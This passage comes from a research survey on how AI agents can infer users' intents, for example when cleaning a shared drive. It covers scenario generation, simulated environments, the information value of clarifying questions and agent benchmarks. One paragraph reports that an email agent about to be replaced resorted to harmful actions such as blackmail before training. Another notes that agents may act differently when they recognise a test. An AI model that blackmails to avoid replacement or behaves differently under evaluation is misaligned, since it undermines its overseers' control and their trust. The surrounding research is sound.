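The models can also agree when users would differ. All twelve might refuse to delete a large report that has no copy, although two of the four intents call for deleting it. Selecting scenarios by disagreement would discard this one, which is among the most useful for the shared drive. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found a related case in which OpenAI's models all declined to write an essay against vaccines. The judges concluded that this broke the specification's rule about presenting any point of view, but a search for disagreement alone would have missed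 the violation.

In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from ten families on tasks that set one value against another, and they report that the models often share leanings. On a scale of everyday values, privacy ranked in the bottom two for every model. A committee of these models would therefore have no member that puts privacy first, though some users do. This finding is compatible with the 70,000 divergent scenarios, because models can have similar priorities on average and still respond differently to particular requests.

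To find out what a user wants, it is better to use one model and change the intent in its instructions. The program would prompt the model several times to predict what a user who wants to free up storage would do with a folder, then do the same for each of the other intents. The formula above removes the random variation between repeated answers, so any remaining difference comes from how the model interprets the intents. The model may still misinterpret an intent, and if it wrongly predicts that all four users would keep the report, the program will discard a good question.

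The score also ignores any intent that isn't on the list. A folder that provides 0 bits about the four candidates might still reveal the user's audit. A program could reserve some of its questions for folders drawn at random from the drive. These questions would provide less information on average if the list is complete, but they would give the user a chance to do something none of the candidates predicts.

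### Scenarios for longer tasks

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated value conflicts that are each a single message, whereas an agent that cleans a drive might take hundreds of steps. Dong and colleagues generated longer scenarios. For each one, a model first writes a computer program that provides a working environment with records and tools. Given that environment and two conflicting values, a model sketches a task and the behaviour that would reveal each value. It then fills in the details and writes two reference runs, one for each value.

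Psychologists checked every task and repaired or rewrote those that failed. Among other things, they checked whether the situation was plausible, whether the two runs were visibly different and whether the task description hid the conflict. Hiding the conflict is useful for intents too, because a user who reads "this folder wastes space" may respond to the hint. The result was 4,335 tasks in 394 environments, far fewer than 410,000, mainly because each task needs a working environment and a human check.

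The same process could start from pairs of intents instead of values. Four intents make six pairs, but 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make almost half a million, so a program would have to concentrate on pairs of likely intents. A single scenario can separate many pairs, so the program would need far fewer scenarios than pairs.

Longer tasks also make the actions harder to compare. Ten duplicates can be deleted in about 3.6 million different orders, and all of them leave the drive in the same state. If a program generated one run for each of the four intents and counted each distinct sequence of steps as a different action, it would score almost any folder at 2 bits. The program should instead compare the final state of the drive and anything else the user cares about, such as emails the agent sent to colleagues.

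It's unclear how far short scenarios can replace long ones. Dong and colleagues gave four models the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and the models' priorities differed markedly between the two formats. A model's prediction about a single folder may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do in the middle of a long clean-up.

*SIGMA* offers some evidence that short scenarios can still be useful for training. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues trained a model only on single messages and tested it as an email agent that was about to be replaced. Its rate of harmful actions, such as blackmail, fell from 79.1 to 3.8 per cent. When the same model wrote its training prompts directly, without matched pairs or checks, the best comparable method reduced the rate to 11.6 per cent. The better scenarios probably account for part of that difference, although *SIGMA*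 also selected its training answers more carefully.

Some of *SIGMA*'s checks would need to change before it could help identify a user's intent. It rejects a pair of tasks if the model already handles both correctly, which makes sense for training. But a folder that every candidate user would find easy to handle can still be the best one to ask about, because they might each handle it differently. *SIGMA* can also check each response against a written specification, while the right action for the shared drive depends on a wish that only the user knows.

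## How to build and simulate the scenarios

A description such as "a drive with one large, outdated report that has no copy" is enough for a yes-or-no question, but neither a user nor an agent can clean up a drive that exists only as a description. To test what an agent would do under each candidate intent, a program needs an environment that responds to actions. If the agent deletes the report, the file has to disappear, the free space has to grow and any link to the report has to break.

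Developers can get such an environment in three ways. A language model can write it as code, or invent each response while the agent acts. Alternatively, a video world model can generate what the agent would see next. (A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what happens after an action.)

### An early version: ReQueST

Researchers were asking people about simulated behaviour before there were language-model agents. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which generates short runs of behaviour and asks a user to judge them. They illustrate it with the trolley problem, in which a train driver can save several people by diverting the train towards one. Someone who counts lives and someone who thinks it wrong to divert a train towards anybody would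 agree in most situations, such as when one track is empty. They disagree only when there is at least one person on the other track and more on the current one. That situation is rare, so ReQueST has to create it.

ReQueST first learns from recorded behaviour which starting states are typical and how actions change them. This gives it an estimate of p(τ), the probability of a run τ. It then searches for the run that maximises

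J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J measures how useful the user's judgement would be, and λ sets how much realism counts. Ideally, J would be the expected improvement in the final agent, but that is too hard to compute. Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes and generate one run for each:

- **Uncertainty:** the run on which several reward models, trained separately on the same judgements, disagree most.
- **High predicted reward:** a run the reward models rate highly, in case they are wrong.
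- **Low predicted reward:** a run they rate as bad, because ordinary behaviour contains few unsafe examples.
- **Novelty:** a run unlike those the user has already judged.

The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the program retrains the reward models. This repeats until the user is satisfied with what the models rate as good and bad. An agent acts on the learned rewards only after that.

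Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In a navigation task, the agent always started training in one corner, far from a trap in the opposite corner. In the test, it started near the trap and had to go around it. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. In two comparison methods, the simulated users gave feedback only on places the agent reached during training. This feedback did not cover the trap, and the agents failed 75 per cent of the time. When the agent started in the same corner in training and testing, however, ReQueST did no better than these methods and sometimes did worse.

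The best balance between realism and information varied by task. In the navigation task, ignoring realism (λ = 0) worked best, which the researchers had designed the task to show. In a car-racing game, allowing only runs that were possible under the world model worked better, because other runs were hard to interpret.

These experiments provide limited evidence about learned simulators. Only the racing game used a learned model of how the world changes, and its runs started from real frames. The researchers programmed the navigation rules by hand, and each navigation question showed a single step. The test on handwritten digits involved no sequence of actions.

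In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with paid contractors. Their agent had to eat apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty people spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena to provide training data for the simulator. Judging the generated clips took another 10 hours, so about 94 per cent of the human time went into the simulator.

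The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement-learning agent ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. With ReQueST, the only falls during training were the contractors' own mistakes, and there were 3 to 20 times fewer of them.

Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers come without warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go. Deleting the only copy of a file is similar, and a simulator would have few examples to learn from because careful users would rarely do it. A programmer can instead write the loss into the simulator's rules.

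### Environments written as code

*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write environments as ordinary programs, at an average cost of $4.12 each. The model first expands a theme into goals, rules and variables. A coding agent turns these into a program, runs it and fixes errors until it works or the budget runs out. The agent also writes a generator for new levels and a validator that checks whether each level's goal is reachable.

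The program keeps the rules of the world separate from what the agent can observe and from how observations appear as text or images. This separation would be useful for building matched pairs of scenarios. For example, a developer could keep the files on a simulated drive the same and change only whether the file list shows that a report has a copy.

Every environment then goes through three checks. First, a simple agent tries it briefly to expose crashes. Second, the generator has to produce valid levels. Third, a weaker and a stronger language model attempt the task. If the weaker one consistently earns more reward, the reward probably depends on luck, so the program discards the environment. The table shows how many of the 100 themes passed each check.

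| | 75 themes written by a model alone | 25 themes that people reviewed | All 100 themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without crashing | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| Also produces valid levels | 64 | 23 | 87 |
| Also passes the reward check | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Average cost per theme | $4.33 | $3.48 | $4.12 |
| Cost per environment that passed | $7.22 | $4.35 | $6.34 |

The success rate was therefore 65 per cent. Zhang, Peng and colleagues selected 36 of the 65 environments to publish, based on variety and suitable difficulty. Human review helped mainly by removing inconsistent rules from vague or wordy themes. The dollar figures presumably leave out the reviewers' time. Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, wrote the code, so newer models may succeed more often.

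These environments are small games, with an average of 471 lines of code and about six possible actions. A realistic shared drive has to do more, but much of the software already exists. A developer can copy a company's folders into a sandbox, an isolated computer system where deletions do no harm. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar compromise for other tools, with agents working on a snapshot of a real database instead of the live service. Because the copied drive uses a real file system, deleting a file has the right effect on the other files, but the copy doesn't include the people who need those files, such as a colleague who will need a report next week.

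AutoEnv's checks would also need to change because they rely on a known reward function, which the user's answers are supposed to reveal. A developer could instead write a scoring rule for each candidate intent and check that a capable agent can satisfy each one.

By 2026, writing environments as code was common. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, list almost 50 systems that do so, for settings such as software repositories, command lines and cloned websites. They consider methods for checking correctness well established but find too little research on fidelity, meaning how closely an environment matches the real one. Only about a fifth of these code-based systems assessed fidelity, so a generated drive might run without errors but not resemble any real company's drive.

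### Language models that play the environment

A language model can also act as the environment. The program gives the model the current state and the agent's action, such as a command to delete a folder, and the model writes what the tool would return. It can simulate systems that nobody has programmed. It can also write messages from people, such as a colleague's complaint about a missing report, although imitating people raises its own problems.

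Simulating scenarios with a language model saves engineering work, but the model has to write a response to every action. If an agent takes 50 actions under each of four intents in 100 scenarios, that is 20,000 responses. A code environment costs money to write but very little to run, so it is the better choice for a scenario that developers will use many times.

Text is also an incomplete record of a world. Li, Jin and colleagues warn that language models used as simulators invent facts, contradict themselves and drift over long runs. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) measured this with eight models. In one part, the models predicted how small simulated worlds would change under fixed rules. A program calculated the right answers, and a prediction counted as correct only if it gave the right item and its exact new value. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and penalised both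 missed changes and invented ones.

| What the model received | Score at the start | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules, no feedback | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| General descriptions, no feedback | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| General descriptions, with the true state after each step | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Without feedback, the score fell by about a third even when the models had detailed rules, but accuracy hardly fell when a program returned the true state after each step. The models scored only about 0.15 when they had to predict the state 48 time units ahead in one go.

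With general descriptions and no feedback, the models were much better at predicting which rules would apply than at predicting the resulting values. A simulated drive with this weakness might correctly show that deleting a folder frees space but get the amount wrong. A user who wants to free storage could then choose the wrong folder.

In the other part of the study, the models had to update a world as a story continued, using tools to record each event and its consequences. When the world's objects and abilities were ready-made, the models met 68 per cent of the cause-and-effect requirements on average. When they started with only a map and had to create the rest, the average fell to 36 per cent.

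These results favour a mixed design. A program would store the files and carry out each deletion, while a language model would write only the parts without fixed rules, such as the text of documents and messages. Li, Jin and colleagues consider combining programmed and learned environments a promising direction. The eight models did not include the strongest ones of late 2026, which may drift less. But even with a very good simulator, there is no reason to have a language model estimate the remaining space when a program can calculate it.

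### Video world models

A video world model generates each frame by predicting it from the earlier frames and the latest action. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Masks to Worlds* that a complete system needs a generator, a way for someone to act and immediately see the result, and a memory that keeps the world consistent.

Google DeepMind's Genie models are an example of progress in this approach. The first model generated 2D worlds, and Genie 2 (Google DeepMind, 2024) generated 3D worlds that stayed consistent for up to a minute. Genie 2 could also show the results of different actions from the same starting frame. To learn what someone wants from a household robot, a program could start with an image of their kitchen and generate two videos, one of the robot throwing leftovers away and one of it storing them.

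Genie 3 ran at 24 frames per second and stayed consistent for minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. Users could change the simulated world with a text prompt as it ran. A program could use such prompts to create a matched pair, for example by changing only the date on the leftovers. The Decoder reported that the range of actions was limited and that simulations with several agents were unreliable.

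Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, Gemini models help keep its worlds coherent. In November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can still drift.

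Large pretrained models avoid much of this data collection. Genie generates a world from a prompt, without the 160 hours of exploration that ReQueST needed. Li, Jin and colleagues describe V-JEPA 2, a world model that predicts compressed representations instead of pixels. After training on a million hours of internet video, it needed only 62 hours of robot data to plan a robot's actions. Google sells access to Genie 4 by subscription, so its cost per scenario is hard to compare with AutoEnv's. People also need time to watch each video or explore each world.

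Video works well for kitchens, roads and other places where the important facts are visible. It works poorly for a shared drive, because the intents there differ over facts that a single screen may not show, such as whether a copy exists in the archive. NeuralOS, a video model of a computer desktop, keeps a record of the system's state between frames, but a developer who can copy the real file system has little reason to generate pictures of it.

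### How simulations fail, and how to notice

A crash is easy to notice. A subtler fault can be worse, because the user's response still looks like evidence about what they want.

Suppose a generated drive doesn't let the user delete anything. The user leaves every file in place, and the program concludes that they want nothing deleted. If attempts under all the candidate intents end in the same state, the drive may have this problem. Before showing the drive to anyone, the program should check that each intent can be carried out in it. It should not rely only on an agent's attempts, since an agent can fail at a task that is possible.

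A simulator can also show the wrong consequences. It might leave the free space unchanged after a user permanently deletes a large file to get more storage, so the user tries something else. A program can catch this by checking simple rules, such as whether free space grows by the size of the deleted file. It can also replay some of the actions on a real file system and compare the results. In AutoEnv, agents occasionally received more reward than the validator's estimate of the maximum, so the estimate was too low.

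Other errors appear only over time. Popular AI gives the example of someone who turns a corner in a generated castle and returns to find an extra tower. Similarly, a folder on a simulated drive might contain a copy of a report the first time the user lists it but not the second time. The program can test for this by listing a folder, working elsewhere and listing it again. The test should last as long as the real task, because Chen and colleagues found that a simulator can be much more accurate at the start than at the end.

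Unrealistic scenarios are harder to detect because everything in them can work correctly. ReQueST's λ limits them, but only if the program has a good model of what is typical. Even if the program starts from one of the user's own folders, it should also ask the user about a few unaltered folders and check whether the inferred intent predicts the answers. Realism also matters because the agent may behave differently if it recognises a test.

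### What one error in five costs

Suppose a user wants to delete either outdated files or only duplicates, and the program considers both intents equally likely. It shows them an outdated report with no copy and a spare copy of the current price list, and asks them to delete one. A user with the first intent should delete the report and a user with the second should delete the spare copy, so an error-free response provides 1 bit of information about the intent.

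Now suppose the simulator sometimes mixes up the two files and records the wrong one as deleted. If this happens in a fifth of cases, the response provides

1 − h(0.2) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits,

where h is the entropy formula used earlier for wrong answers. The program then needs nearly four responses to get as much information as one error-free response would provide. If the user also makes a mistake one time in ten, the recorded response is wrong 26 per cent of the time and provides only 0.17 bits. The user's mistakes alone would leave 0.53 bits.

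These figures assume that the program uses the simulator's true failure rate. If it accounts only for the user's mistakes, it will be 90 per cent confident after one response but right only 74 per cent of the time.

Repeating the question can make this worse. Suppose the fault depends on the scenario, so the simulator makes the same mix-up on every run. After three matching responses, the program would assign 99.9 per cent probability to its answer but be right only about 80 per cent of the time. Testing the same two intents in a separately built environment would work better, because that environment is less likely to have the same fault.

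### Whether anyone has separated intents this way

ReQueST comes closest to using a generative world model to separate user intents. Its uncertainty objective searches for behaviour on which several reward models disagree, and each model is in effect a guess at what the user wants. But Reddy and colleagues simulated the users with programs. Rahtz and colleagues used human contractors, but chose clips only for high or low predicted reward, without the uncertainty objective. They told the contractors how to score the clips, so the scores reflected an assigned goal. Neither study described the guesses about user intent in plain language or used a language-model agent.

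Two arXiv searches for work on ReQueST found only these two studies. Both searches used ReQueST's terms, so they could have missed a system described in other words. On this evidence, using a generative world model to tell apart real users' intents is still a proposal.

Researchers could use existing models to generate pairs of outcomes, show them to people, and infer what each person wants. They could then check whether those inferences predict what the person does in their own kitchen or on their own drive.

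## How to get answers from people, and when an agent should ask

Once a program has built a scenario that separates the candidate intents, a person has to respond to it. They could do the task themselves, correct an agent's attempt, choose between two finished results or answer a question. These responses differ in how much they reveal and how much of the person's time they take.

To give a demonstration, the user would clean up the shared drive by hand while a program recorded every step. The recording might reveal wishes that nobody had thought to ask about, such as wanting a folder of contract copies left alone. It would also include slips and habits, and most of the user's decisions would fit every candidate intent, so they wouldn't help identify the right one.

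To get corrections, the agent would clean up the drive and the user would undo its mistakes. Each correction shows where the agent misjudged the user's wishes. A file the user leaves alone is weaker evidence of what they want, because they may not have looked at it.

To choose between outcomes, the user would see two cleaned-up versions of the drive and pick one. They don't have to explain the choice, so this suits wishes that are hard to put into words. But like a yes-or-no answer, it provides at most one bit of information, and the user may dislike both versions. The agent can instead ask a question about the exact file on which the candidates disagree, but this helps only if the user understands the question and knows the answer.

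### What demonstrations and corrections cost

Datasets of computer tasks give an idea of the time involved. For *OpenCUA* (2025), people recorded 22,000 tasks, mostly of their own choosing, for about $20,000, or less than a dollar per task. The recordings in *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) are longer, with a median of 121 steps. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates how long a person needs to turn web research into a finished document.

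Two other projects show the effort needed to give feedback on an agent's work. *MAADBench* (2026) cites earlier research in which people marked the errors in recorded runs, and annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) labelled each step. The best figures on asking questions come from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), in which 76 people described pictures to an assistant and answered its questions.

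| What people did | Average or typical time |
|---|---|
| Recorded a short computer task (*OpenCUA*) | 6 minutes |
| Recorded a long computer task (Lù and colleagues) | 12 minutes, not counting the time to design it |
| Produced a document from web research (*The Hard Part Comes After Search*) | 3 hours |
| Checked whether a recording followed an instruction (Lù and colleagues) | 15 minutes |
| Marked the errors in an agent's run (*MAADBench*) | 35 minutes, plus 80 minutes of checks by others |
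| Labelled each step of an agent's run (*OSWorld-Pro*) | 5 to 20 hours |
| Wrote a request and answered about four questions (M R and colleagues) | 8 minutes |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. A full demonstration of how to clean a drive takes the user's time and also leaves the agent nothing to do on that drive, so it is worth the effort only if it helps with later drives or other people's. An answer to the agent's question can help with the current task.

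Long demonstrations are also less reliable than assumed in the maze experiments. Lù and colleagues dropped 327 of their 850 recordings as examples of success because reviewers raised concerns that nobody could resolve. The people who made the recordings worked from written instructions, which a user cleaning a drive would not have.

A program then has to interpret the recording, which is difficult when two intents differ in one detail. Lù and colleagues had people record themselves following each of two closely related instructions, then asked models whether a given recording satisfied a given instruction. In one case, the person drew a pentagon where the instruction asked for a triangle, but finished the rest of the design correctly. GPT-5.5, the best of eleven models, was 80.9 per cent accurate on the harder set, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A program that infers intents from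 demonstrations could make similar mistakes.

Language models can produce recordings much more cheaply, at about $0.60 each in *AgentSynth* (2025). But these recordings show how a model carries out an instruction, so they aren't evidence of what a particular user wants.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent should ask a question if the answer is expected to improve the outcome by more than the interruption costs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this old idea from decision theory into a procedure for language-model agents. Let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives to intent θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action a to a user with that intent. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

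V(b) = max over a of [ sum over θ of b(θ) × U(θ, a) ].

Each possible answer y to a question q would change the agent's beliefs to b_y. The *value of information* is the expected improvement from hearing the answer before acting:

VoI(q) = [ sum over y of p(y | q) × V(b_y) ] − V(b).

If c is the penalty for asking one question, the agent picks the question with the highest VoI(q) − c. If that difference is positive, the agent asks the question. Otherwise, it acts. When values are measured as losses, VoI is how much the answer is expected to reduce the Bayesian regret.

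Suppose a question takes five minutes of the user's time, including the time to get back to other work, and the four intents for the shared drive are equally likely. Under two of them, the user wants to delete a large, outdated report that has no copy, and under three, the user wants to delete the folder of old reports that have copies in the archive. The first two rows of the table use the losses from the earlier comparison of these items. In the last two rows, deletion is permanent and rewriting the report would take 40 hours.

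| Item | Loss if wrongly deleted | Loss if wrongly kept | Expected loss without asking | Value of an error-free answer | Value if one answer in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single report, recoverable | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Folder of reports with copies | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Single report, permanent deletion, plenty of space | 40 hours | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 0 |
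| Single report, permanent deletion, drive full | 40 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 0 |

Asking about the recoverable report isn't worth a five-minute interruption. If one answer settled a hundred similar reports, asking would be worthwhile, because the answer would be worth about four hours even with occasional errors. The folder is worth asking about even if the answer applies to nothing else.

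The third row shows that an agent doesn't always need to ask just because an action is permanent. Keeping the report wastes at most six minutes, so the agent should keep it and carry on. The agent should consider asking only when keeping the file also causes serious problems, as in the last row, where colleagues can't save their work until someone frees up space.

Even then, a single answer may be useless because it can't change what the agent should do. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and the user says "delete". Deleting the report has a 10 per cent chance of losing 40 hours, an expected loss of 4 hours. Keeping it has a 90 per cent chance of losing 4 hours, an expected loss of 3.6 hours. The agent should therefore keep the report whatever the user says.

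A second answer can change the decision. If the user says "delete" twice and the errors are independent, the chance that they want the report kept falls to about 1.2 per cent, and deleting it has an expected loss of about half an hour. Asking two questions reduces the overall expected loss from 2 hours to 35 minutes, and answering them takes at most 10 minutes. But an agent that considers one question at a time, as Dong, Hu and colleagues' agent does, would never ask the first question.

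The agent should ask the second question in a different form, perhaps showing the report's first page, to make the errors more nearly independent. Better still, it could copy the report to another disk before deleting it, which would take a few minutes and make the deletion recoverable.

### How well agents estimate the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues have a language model estimate how likely each intent is, predict how a user with each intent would answer, and revise its estimates for every possible answer. The researchers tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping online. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives by hand for each condition.

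The agent also responded to the stakes. Correctly diagnosing a disease was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal, and the agent kept asking about diseases for several rounds after a method based on a confidence threshold had stopped.

The rule did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In a set of games that combined animals and diseases, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 using the rule with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule could not do worse on average than never asking, so the model must have overestimated what some answers would be worth. Its probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

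The experiments also used a fixed set of possible actions and the same penalty for every question, but an agent working on a shared drive would probably annoy the user more with its tenth question of the morning than with its first.

### Removing information from solvable tasks

To measure how much missing information matters, researchers can take tasks that agents already do well and delete part of the instructions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, did this at the data company Scale AI. They distinguish four kinds of information:

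- **Goal:** what to produce, as when a user says "write the summary" without saying of what.
- **Constraint:** the rules to follow, such as whether the "top" customers are those with the highest revenue or the most orders.
- **Input:** which file or data source to use.
- **Context:** background knowledge, such as which team "the team" refers to.

The tasks came from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (using software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs). A language model marked the removable pieces of each instruction. It rated each piece by how badly a wrong guess would hurt and how easily an agent could guess it, then removed one or two.

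Agents attempted each shortened variant of a task several times. Pu and colleagues labelled a variant *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and *benign* if the agent reached the same successful result each time. They discarded variants that had become different but valid tasks. For example, removing the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", and an agent that finds them all has made no mistake. The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign.

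In a second set of runs, agents could question a simulated user who knew the original instructions and answered questions only about the missing pieces. The table shows the percentage of MCP-Atlas tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Full instructions | One piece missing | One missing, can ask | Two pieces missing | Two missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
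| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

Asking restored 13.2 points for Opus 4.5 when one piece was missing and 41.9 points when two were missing. Four of the five models did better with two pieces missing than with one, possibly because a larger gap is easier to notice. But the two groups contain different tasks, with only 38 in the first and 62 in the second, so the difference may be due to chance.

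Asking helped most when the missing information was essential. On the outcome-critical MCP-Atlas tasks, Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 14 to 70 per cent when it could ask. Asking helped less on TheAgentCompany, where the models often failed even with full instructions, and on SWE-Bench Pro, where most of them hardly asked. GPT-5.2 was the exception on SWE-Bench Pro. It asked in 81 per cent of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent.

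### How much each question achieves

Two models can gain the same amount from asking very different numbers of questions. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each completed 32 more of the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks when they could ask. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over three attempts at each task, or about six per additional task completed, while GPT-5.2 asked about 14 per additional task.

Pu and colleagues also told Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was. When the instructions described a busy executive, Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions and its average progress through the tasks rose by 16.7 points. When they described a user sitting beside it, waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The first 124 questions therefore added about 0.13 points each, and the other 142 added about 0.06 each. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have skipped mostly the less useful questions when the user was busy.

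*Asking What Matters* (2026), which analysed 700 software tasks with incomplete instructions, likewise warns that extra questions can waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant information.

### Vague instructions and missing ones

A vague detail in an instruction can do more harm than a missing one. Pu and colleagues compared three ways of removing information from the same 233 candidate variants of TheAgentCompany tasks. Gemini 3 Flash completed 29.6 per cent of the variants when they deleted the information, 27.5 per cent when they replaced it with a generic phrase such as "an appropriate format", and 19.2 per cent when they replaced it with a vague reference such as "the file". Their explanation is that a vague phrase encourages the agent to pick something that fits and continue, whereas a gap may lead it to notice that information is missing. If a user says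 "delete the old folder" and the drive has three old folders, an agent may delete the first one it finds.

That comparison used one model on one benchmark. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues found the opposite with newer models, including GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3. Agents met all the requirements less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous.

| What was unclear | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing | Estimate with answers, ambiguous | Estimate with answers, missing |
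|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 31.6% | 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% | 34.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint | 33.7% | 0.0% | 36.8% | 3.2% |

The vague versions in the two tests probably differed in how much information they gave the agent. The agent could still learn from an ambiguous restriction in *AM-Bench* that a restriction existed, while it can learn almost nothing from "the file."

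The agents got no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how answers would have changed the results. Wherever an agent asked, they replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness given full instructions. By this estimate, a missing goal becomes less harmful than an ambiguous one, which fits Pu and colleagues' explanation that agents are more likely to ask about an obvious gap.

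Missing constraints are the worrying case for the shared drive. Agents rarely asked about them, so answers to their questions would have raised success to only 3.2 per cent. A user who wants nothing deleted may therefore never be asked about deletion.

How often agents asked depended on the harness as well as the model. Averaged over the five models, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. A developer may therefore be able to make an agent ask more often by changing the harness instead of retraining the model.

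### How late an answer can come

An answer is of little use if it arrives after the agent has deleted a folder. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, published in May 2026, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured how quickly answers lose their value. They took 84 of the LHAW variants, stopped the agents from asking questions, and instead inserted a message with the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the actions that the agent would normally need. In other runs, the agent had full instructions or never received the information. They did 6,048 runs with four models, all from 2025.

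The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool-use tasks are from MCP-Atlas, and the code repairs are from SWE-Bench Pro.

| Missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, tool use | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
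| Goal, code repair | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Constraint, code repair | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
| Input, code repair | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal helped almost as much when it came 10 per cent of the way through as at the start, but by 70 per cent it no longer helped. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. If the agent learned early that this meant a CSV file, it produced one. By the 90 per cent mark, every model had already finished the work in the wrong format. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it themselves.

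The results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none. In the code repairs, even an answer 90 per cent of the way through was better than none. An agent can rewrite code when it learns something new, so late information still helps. The table's only large drop below the "never" column is for tool-use inputs at 90 per cent, and it comes from just 28 combinations of task and model. The other rows have between 18 and 31 each. On TheAgentCompany, success rates were too low to show a clear effect of timing.

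An agent cleaning a drive can rearrange folders again if an answer arrives late, but it can't restore a permanently deleted file. It could therefore send its questions at once and start with the reversible work, so that the answers arrive before it has to delete anything.

Models that chose when to ask for information asked too late. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which agents could ask questions and the prompt warned that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

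### Training agents to ask better questions

Instructions alone don't reliably fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to ask either questioned the user about every request or asked questions too vague to help. They therefore use separate rewards to train when to ask and what to ask. The first depends on whether the request was ambiguous, and the second measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly scores questions by how far the reply shifts the model's beliefs towards the true goal.

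Rewarding an agent for individual questions can greatly increase its success rate. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task called Ask-to-Act, in which a simulated household robot has to fetch a particular object. The user might ask for "the cup" when there are several in the house, so the robot has to look around and ask about colour, size or location. A small model rewarded only for fetching the right object never succeeded. Adding rewards for steps such as picking up the right cup raised its success rate in unfamiliar homes to 34.9 per cent. Adding rewards for useful questions as well, as judged by a language model, raised it to 89.8 per cent.

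Success fell to 65.2 per cent on tasks with new kinds of ambiguity, such as four similar cups where training had included only two. The robot also asked roughly 2.5 times as many questions as it needed. GPT-4o, working from camera images without this training, succeeded in about a quarter of the tests in unfamiliar homes.

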